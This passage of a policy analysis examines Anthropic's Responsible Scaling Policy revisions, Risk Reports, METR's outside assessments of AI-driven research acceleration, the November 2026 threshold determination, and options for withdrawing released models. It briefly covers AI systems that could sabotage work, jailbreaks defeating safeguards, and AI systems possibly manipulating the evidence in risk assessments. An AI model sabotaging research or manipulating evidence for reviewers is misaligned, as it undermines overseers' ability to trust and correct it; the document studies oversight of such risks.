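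The evidence that a company could not meet the security requirements alone is limited. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is currently not possible without help from national security agencies. But the more immediate change concerned level 4, which protects against theft by states. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required this protection at the next thresholds, and version 3.0 made it a recommendation to the industry. Level 4 may also be too expensive for a company acting alone, but RAND's judgement about level 5 does not show this.

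Ambiguous tests are also a better reason to doubt the old policy's political effect than to drop the pause, because the rule-out standard was designed to handle ambiguity and did so for Opus 4.

Williams and Freund describe a further reason, which also applied to Karnofsky's ban on storage. A burdensome fallback gives a developer an incentive not to declare that a threshold has been met. Drafters can reduce this incentive by having someone outside the company decide whether the threshold has been met, which Anthropic did not do.

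### Its own plans and its advice to the industry

Version 3 replaces the earlier ascending safety levels with a three-column table. The first column describes a threshold, the second describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions, and the third describes what the whole industry ought to do. This condensed form of the table uses the wording of version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
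|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
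| AI systems trusted with sensitive work that could carry out sabotage | Describe abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of AI development, test alignment and safeguards, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument covering users backed by major states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI itself |

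Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for the first and third thresholds but does not guarantee it. It acknowledges that it promises less for the other two than it thinks the danger calls for. The old policy hid this gap by leaving the higher safety levels mostly undefined. The thresholds no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain why.

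Much of the second column depends on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't reach them.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such goal. In February 2026, the company aimed to become at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, by January 2027. It built an automated system, compared the system's findings with several months of bounty results, and declared the goal complete in October. Anthropic met this dated, fairly specific target early, but if it had missed, the policy would have required it to explain why, but not to change its training or sales.

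### The rules for Risk Reports

Risk Reports have largely replaced the pause in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each covers all publicly released models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. These internal models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication.

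Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the kinds described above. In the second case, the analysis is due within 30 days of the finding.

In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed any of the thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also report where its practice departed from what the previous report described. The policy does not specify what happens if Anthropic concludes that the benefits do not justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide on any plans for development and deployment.

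If Anthropic relies on a comparison with its rivals, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what the world gains if it continues, and what it has done to seek regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is an improvement on the old footnote, because the Trust had only a consulting role under version 2.2.

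Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's officials, its board or the Trust decide whether a report meets that description. Since April 2026, the Trust can also demand a review at any time and must approve the reviewer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish what they like as long as they protect confidential details.

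The schedule is less impressive because Anthropic can act before reviewers finish. They receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. In July, the company also stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees instead.

### When the current text still requires a delay

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, seems to be the latest. Only its Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay anything, and only in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold.

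| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
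| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, available at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

This table omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and its rivals are not all careful. It also has no duty to delay if it doesn't know enough about its rivals, and clear evidence will be hard to get because developers closely guard the abilities of their unreleased models. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to apply the safeguards when it was unsure about a model, but Anthropic may now continue when it is unsure about its competitors.

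To see how far the fallback has moved, suppose a model passes a threshold, its safeguards need another six months, and no temporary measure is good enough.

| Policy | If every rival is demonstrably careful | If one rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 (2023) | Stop training and lock down the weights | The same, outside an extreme emergency |
| Version 2.2 (2025) | Withdraw the model or delete its weights, and train nothing as capable until the security is ready | The same, unless the board lowers the required safeguards |
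| Version 3.4 (2026) | Delay only if the model is past the AI research threshold | No delay, but explain the decision in a Risk Report |

Anthropic declared in November 2026 that the AI research threshold had been met, so its duty to delay now depends on what it knows about its rivals. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, version 2.2 required, at a minimum, security against theft by states. If that version had still been in force, Anthropic would have needed either that security or a board vote to waive the requirement.

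The policy also states no fallback if Anthropic's ASL-3 protections fail, though Anthropic promises unconditionally to maintain them. Anthropic would have to report the change, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but this adds no obligation.

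### Was the old promise ever unconditional?

Zvi Mowshowitz and a number of LessWrong commenters had read the earlier policy as unconditional, and many of them saw the rewrite as a broken promise. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably.

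Karnofsky is right that the policy was always open to revision, since even the first version had a procedure for amendments. But the warning about rivals that he describes was in the footnote only from October 2024. The 2023 text mentioned only a reckless actor in an extreme emergency, and it explicitly ruled out the danger of other companies' models as an excuse for Anthropic's. Readers were right to take that version as binding, whatever ordinary competitors did.

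But Anthropic itself overlooked the footnote when it explained the rewrite. In version 3.0, it described the previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", so it has little reason to blame readers who also missed the exception.

Williams and Freund minded the loss of the pause less than other critics did, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to use it. They still think the promise was useful, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A Risk Report that admits to high risk while defending a release will probably attract far less attention.

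They also point out that the default has reversed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. The two arrangements would give similar results if everyone knew what everyone else was doing, but different results when information is poor.

In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer dropping it openly, because using the exception would give Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models add little risk even when they add a lot. The current policy has a similar problem, since Anthropic can still justify a release by comparison with rivals, though it now needs the Trust's approval.

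They do not consider a pause with a time limit. For example, Anthropic could have promised to stop training for three months whenever required safeguards were late, then publish its reasons for resuming training or staying paused. Rivals would gain three months at most, and the public would still get a clear signal.

### The voluntary delay of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model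 over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

The training delay is a fallback with no trigger condition and no defined required response. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January. Outsiders can't check this standard because Anthropic has not published what progress would satisfy it. The company did reassign dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

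The delay weakens the collective-action argument a little. Anthropic judged it could delay for six weeks without any agreement from its rivals, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But the old promise had no time limit, and a six-week delay does not show that the company could survive a year-long pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development in general "infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but gives no test for that belief.

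Amodei also wants laws that block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This is an if-then commitment much like Anthropic's own from 2023, except that it would also bind competitors. Anthropic may also write some of its voluntary steps into formal rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap sets a January 15, 2027 deadline for a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

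## Anthropic's AI research threshold, declared met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It had said in a document dated one day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold. Both statements can be true because Anthropic can meet this trigger condition through the pace of its research as a whole, and a forecast of that pace is enough.

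### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

The threshold concerns AI systems that take over the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, because it thinks AI systems are probably strongest there and other fields are harder to assess. Faster AI progress would also bring the other dangers closer.

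Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, sets two conditions for the threshold, and meeting either is enough. The substitution condition is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

The pace condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The pace must also be twice that of the fastest stretch of at least three model generations Anthropic has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues.

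The cause of the doubling need only be "plausible", which is a low bar. Anthropic must "expect" the doubling itself, but the policy gives no minimum probability or date. On a literal reading, a company that expects its progress to double in five years already meets that part of the condition. Anthropic surely doesn't mean this, and adding "within six months" and a minimum probability could rule it out.

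### Why double means 81-fold

In Anthropic's example of a baseline year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one year, an 81-fold rise (9 × 9). Because each year's progress multiplies the last, an 18-fold rise would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

If computing power still grows threefold in the faster year, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers would need to speed up by much more than threefold. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally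 and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the work done. Tripling progress therefore takes nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at perhaps tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

The same arithmetic shows how high Anthropic set its threshold. METR's draft framework has a trigger that applies when researchers become more than twice as fast. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling their speed would make algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, far below what Anthropic's pace condition requires.

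Anthropic revised the threshold twice in 2026. In April it changed how it would judge whether it had met the threshold, describing the revision as mostly clarification, with some substantive changes to match what it had meant all along. In July it decided that a doubling of the pace does not count if AI is only offsetting a slowdown. For example, if progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold, AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argued that the pace will probably hold steady in such a case, while the threshold is supposed to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

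The July decision makes sense if the concern is runaway acceleration. It also means a company could come to depend on AI systems for most of its research without meeting the pace condition. Anthropic covers some of the danger of such dependence under its separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR has reviewed Anthropic's rulings on AI research since the first Risk Report, in February 2026. In May, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It considered the staff survey weak evidence, partly because few people took part and partly because its own research had found that answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release.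 It added that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a large speed-up short of full automation, which the pace condition covers.

Anthropic's next ruling came in its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests were saturated and could no longer tell strong models apart. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to order an outside review of the report but, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had not used it.

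*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the public and private versions of that report, which differed on the key number, the size of the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

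METR saw the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called an early warning threshold. From Anthropic's private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it suggested that publishing "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

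"Less than 2" was literally true of 1.97, but the gap was much smaller than the uncertainty, and a reader could as easily have taken the phrase to mean 1.3. The burden of proof mattered even more. In 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a weapons threshold, its policy required it to act as though the model had. Under that rule, the private admission that a factor of 2 was plausible would probably have been enough to bring the commitment into force in August. Under version 3.4, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic "determines" that it is.

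### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's second report of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about the pace itself and draws on much better access than METR's earlier work. In September, METR (2026) had checked Claude Mythos 5.1 mostly with information that Anthropic supplied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would get employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners.

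| METR publication | What the evaluators worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Check of Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of testing | Could review and edit it |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal Risk Report alone | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Assessment of the pace of research, 5 November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

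About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They looked at benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and how employees used AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models.

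Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

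| Choice of analysis | Estimated pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. It suggested two explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

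The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and then returned to its old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument. Anthropic's estimates had also risen, from at least 1.5 in a September system card to about 1.7 in a later one.

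Even an exact figure of 1.9 would not establish whether Anthropic had met the pace condition, because METR's baseline differs slightly from the policy's. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy also requires a pace twice that of the fastest extended period without much help from AI. If that period was 1.2 times as fast as METR's baseline (a hypothetical figure), the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 when measured against it. METR warned that a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it was.

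### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. One staff researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, but another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, although the average is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate.

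METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that this puts AI's share of the change below half.

Tadepalli borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. If AI quadruples the labour and compute stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its compute, progress is four times as fast, and compute supplies a little under half of the gain. Applying the same split to METR's 80% attributes about 44% to AI.

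The objection makes regulatory limits on experiment compute look more useful. It matters less for Anthropic's threshold, because 44% of a doubling is still a "substantial" part. The 1.4 estimate and the choice of baseline are stronger reasons to doubt that Anthropic had observed a true doubling by October.

Finally, the pace condition requires that the trend be likely to bring more acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take that finding on trust.

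### What readers could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include forecasts of how future models will perform. METR showed in a table where redactions mattered, but it concluded that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

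Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is better than most, because a detailed recipe for faster AI research could speed up the race that the threshold is meant to warn about. But the public will then have the least evidence when the danger is greatest. One remedy is to show the unredacted text to someone with public authority. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it.

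### The determination in a share prospectus

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in the documents for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of these documents. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

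In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". It said it had not relied on what it had observed from current models. The amendment also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

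This is why the Mythos 5.2 system card of 9 November does not contradict the filing. In the card, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers and that the company did not consider the threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 6 November, Cotra had interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later on different grounds, relying on what it expected.

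A trigger that responds to forecasts lets a company act sooner, as a safety margin does for a test score. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on 1 January and the company waits for a full year of results to confirm it. By then its models will have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and helped with the research that produced their successors.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It also did not explain what had changed in the eight days since it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's report came out in the middle of those eight days, but Anthropic did not say whether the report played a part.

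On 12 November, Zinner could find no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that the threshold had been met. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss its thresholds in each Risk Report, but not to announce promptly that it has met one. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important risks before the sale, and that requirement, rather than the policy, determined when investors received the news.

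### What the determination set off

The determination set off very little on paper. The table lists the duties and plans in version 3.4 that bear on the threshold.

| Duty or plan | What sets it off | Position after 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of a Risk Report | The report covers a model past the threshold and omits evidence that matters | Not due until Anthropic rules that a particular model is past it |
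| Analysis of one internal model within 30 days | A finding that this model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Not set off by a ruling about future models |
| Delay | Such a model exists or is imminent, and Anthropic is either clearly alone or has only careful rivals | Probably not required |
| Work on security, logging, alignment and red-teaming | Nothing, because Anthropic had already planned it | Continues |
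| Next Risk Report | Three to six months after the last one | Due by mid-February 2027 |

The duties of review and delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models it concludes are past the threshold. But the pace condition describes a company's progress rather than a model, so Anthropic can meet the threshold without having a highly capable model. That seems to be its situation now. The delay clause also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the determination relies on expected models, so it may be closer to applying than the outside review clause. Even then, Anthropic could not easily claim a clear lead, because OpenAI rated its newest model High for AI self-improvement a week after the determination.

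A drafter could close the gap by adding the sentence "Once the pace condition is met, every model that we use for AI research counts as highly capable." The next Risk Report would then need an outside review if Anthropic redacted it as heavily as METR's assessment.

Anthropic says in a footnote that its list of planned measures, such as security research and central logs of AI development, only summarises plans made elsewhere in the policy and adds no new ones. Anthropic does not have to finish any of these measures before it trains another model.

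Before the determination, METR had already done much of what the policy asks of an outside reviewer, although Anthropic had no duty to allow it. This was useful, but such review depends on Anthropic continuing to offer access. Anthropic will also need good reviewers more as its models improve. It warns in its recommendations for the whole industry that at this threshold AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that reviewers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

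### Was the six-week delay a required response?

Anthropic announced a delay to its next model's pretraining twenty days after the determination. The policy did not require this delay. A delay under the policy would last until Anthropic met a standard, such as having a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. The timing suggests a connection to the determination, but Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

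On 12 September, before the determination and during METR's assessment, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In November, however, Anthropic acted alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the October prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would slow down only together with its rivals, and that the only step it would take alone was to admit embedded evaluators.

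The delay will probably not slow AI progress much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the 42-day delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the large run can use any improvements researchers find before it begins. The estimate excludes what the safety and security staff achieve in those six weeks, which was Amodei's stated purpose for the delay.

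A smaller measure announced in the same essay addresses the threshold more directly. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The pace condition concerns models that speed up the creation of their successors, and the wait delays each model's contribution to the next. If Anthropic produced a new model every ten weeks (an invented figure), the wait would take up a fifth of each cycle. Research would slow by less than a fifth, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

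## Restricting or withdrawing a model after release

Delaying a new model withholds something customers have never used, but a developer may also discover that a model is too dangerous after millions of people have come to rely on it. The response then depends on what the developer promised to do about released models and whether it still controls the model.

### How a released model can turn out to be too dangerous

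A model's weights stay the same after release unless the developer updates them, but people keep finding new uses for the model. They also spend far more time on it than its testers did. If 50 testers each work on a model for 40 hours, they spend 2,000 hours in total, while a million users who each try it for six minutes on the first day spend 100,000. Few users want anything dangerous, but one of them may find a prompt that brings out an ability the testers missed.

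Developers add tools after release, too. A model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry out part of one once it can run code and browse the web. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included some margin for capability gains from the company's own fine-tuning products, or from further training by someone who stole the model, but described such gains as very difficult to estimate.

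Sometimes the developer knew about the dangerous ability before release, but a safeguard later fails because someone finds a jailbreak or an engineer misconfigures a filter. The model had already met the trigger condition, and the only change is that the required safeguard no longer works.

The estimated danger can also change while the model and its safeguards stay the same, for instance if the developer learns that far more people are trying to misuse the model than it had assumed.

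Companies can also raise a danger threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepts in its August Risk Report that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but judges them to be below the new threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. He also expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. If the model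 is already on sale, this would cost the developer far less than restricting or withdrawing it.

### Six steps, from a tighter filter to deletion

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists restrictions a developer can place on particular users, on how often people can use a model, on its features and on its permitted uses. The most severe option it lists is shutting the model down. Deleting the weights is even more severe than a shutdown.

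| Step | What the developer needs beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter filters | Classifiers it can retrain quickly | They block more legitimate work, and attackers may get around them again |
| Limits on users or features | A way to identify users and switch off single features | A banned user can open another account |
| Access for vetted customers only | A vetting process | A vetted organisation can leak its access |
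| Replacement by an older model | An older model that is below the threshold and still available | Customers' products may stop working properly |
| Full withdrawal | Contracts that allow it | Thieves can still take the weights |
| Deletion of the weights | Knowledge of where every copy is | Nobody can undo it, and it achieves nothing once someone else has a copy |

The first five steps deal with misuse by customers, and deletion deals with theft. Neither approach helps much with the other problem. For example, a company whose filter has failed gains little by deleting the weights. A promise to take "appropriate action" doesn't specify which problem the company will solve.

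A developer can adjust filters by degrees. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity filters to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic says it can change the width of this band. A wider band catches harmful requests more reliably but also blocks more ordinary security work. The company can also narrow the band, and The Next Web notes that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026. A rule for released models should therefore cover loosening safeguards as well as tightening them.

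### Anthropic's clauses, before and after February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the most complete rules for this situation. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not apply them immediately, it had to "act promptly" to reduce the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as the full standard, such as switching to a weaker model for one subject or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures qualified, Anthropic would choose the one that changed the customer's experience least.

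If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model (take it off the market) and replace it with one below the capability threshold. The model could return once the safeguards met the standard. If the problem was security, Anthropic would delete the weights. It expected to rarely need these stronger steps.

"Promptly" has no set time limit, so in a real emergency an outsider could not have said whether three weeks was too long. The same two officials also judged whether an interim measure gave enough assurance, again without needing the board's approval. Replacing a model requires a weaker one that the company still runs. As developers retire old models and each new one crosses more thresholds, they may eventually have no suitable replacement.

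The deletion clause also conflicted with Anthropic's November 2025 promise to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. A theft risk that no interim measure could reduce might count as extreme, but Anthropic did not say so. Keeping a copy on an isolated machine would satisfy both promises, so the conflict would have mattered only if the company had been unable to secure even that copy.

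The policy also required Anthropic to test new models and, as needed, existing ones to detect problems. Anthropic had to reapprove its safeguards at least once a year and rehearse its response to severe jailbreaks, including restricting access.

Anthropic's current policy has no clause on interim measures, de-deployment or deletion. An earlier clause required taking the model off the market. Now, if a safeguard lapses, the company has to report it, generally in a Risk Report that may come up to six months later.

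Anthropic has written part of a replacement outside the policy. In June 2026 it proposed a framework for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic will start applying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

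This is a usable trigger condition for a failed safeguard, something the policy never had. But Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is late for a first response. The proposal also has no criterion for when preliminary measures are too weak and the model must be withdrawn.

### The equivalents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

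OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to reassess released models but make no promise to withdraw them. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a new assessment when the company significantly changes how it deploys a model, for instance by allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. If evidence suggests that the safeguards are not working, OpenAI will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. The framework does not specify what happens to the model during the review or after an unfavourable result. The general rule that a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release arguably implies that OpenAI should withdraw a model without them, but OpenAI could reply that the rule no longer applies once a model is released.

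Google DeepMind's second framework, from February 2025, described updating a model's safety case after release as testers attack the safeguards and researchers revise their view of the threat. The company might also update the safeguards. This approach handles a revised danger level well, which OpenAI's text barely covers. But the framework doesn't specify what happens if the safety case no longer holds up.

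### An incident-response plan

Two years before Anthropic first applied ASL-3, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that AI companies borrow from the way computer-security teams handle break-ins (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023, *Deployment corrections*). Their framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

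Most of the useful work happens in the first stage, when the company sets the thresholds at which it will act, puts a dedicated team in charge, and agrees with its customers that it may restrict or shut down a model. It can then use any of the steps in the table above, alone or in combination. The second stage depends on continuous logging, because without a record of how people use a model, the company can't tell whether anyone has misused it.

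O'Brien and colleagues also note that companies might not follow such a plan, because a shutdown harms the company that carries it out and competitors who do nothing may win its customers. They therefore recommend an industry-wide standard. Their plan is more a method for filling in the five parts than a commitment, since each company would still choose its own thresholds. The plan also applies only where the developer, or a company hosting the model for it, controls access.

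### The Commission's power under Article 93

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may "where necessary and appropriate" request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, whether or not the provider has promised to do so. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale risk from the most capable models.

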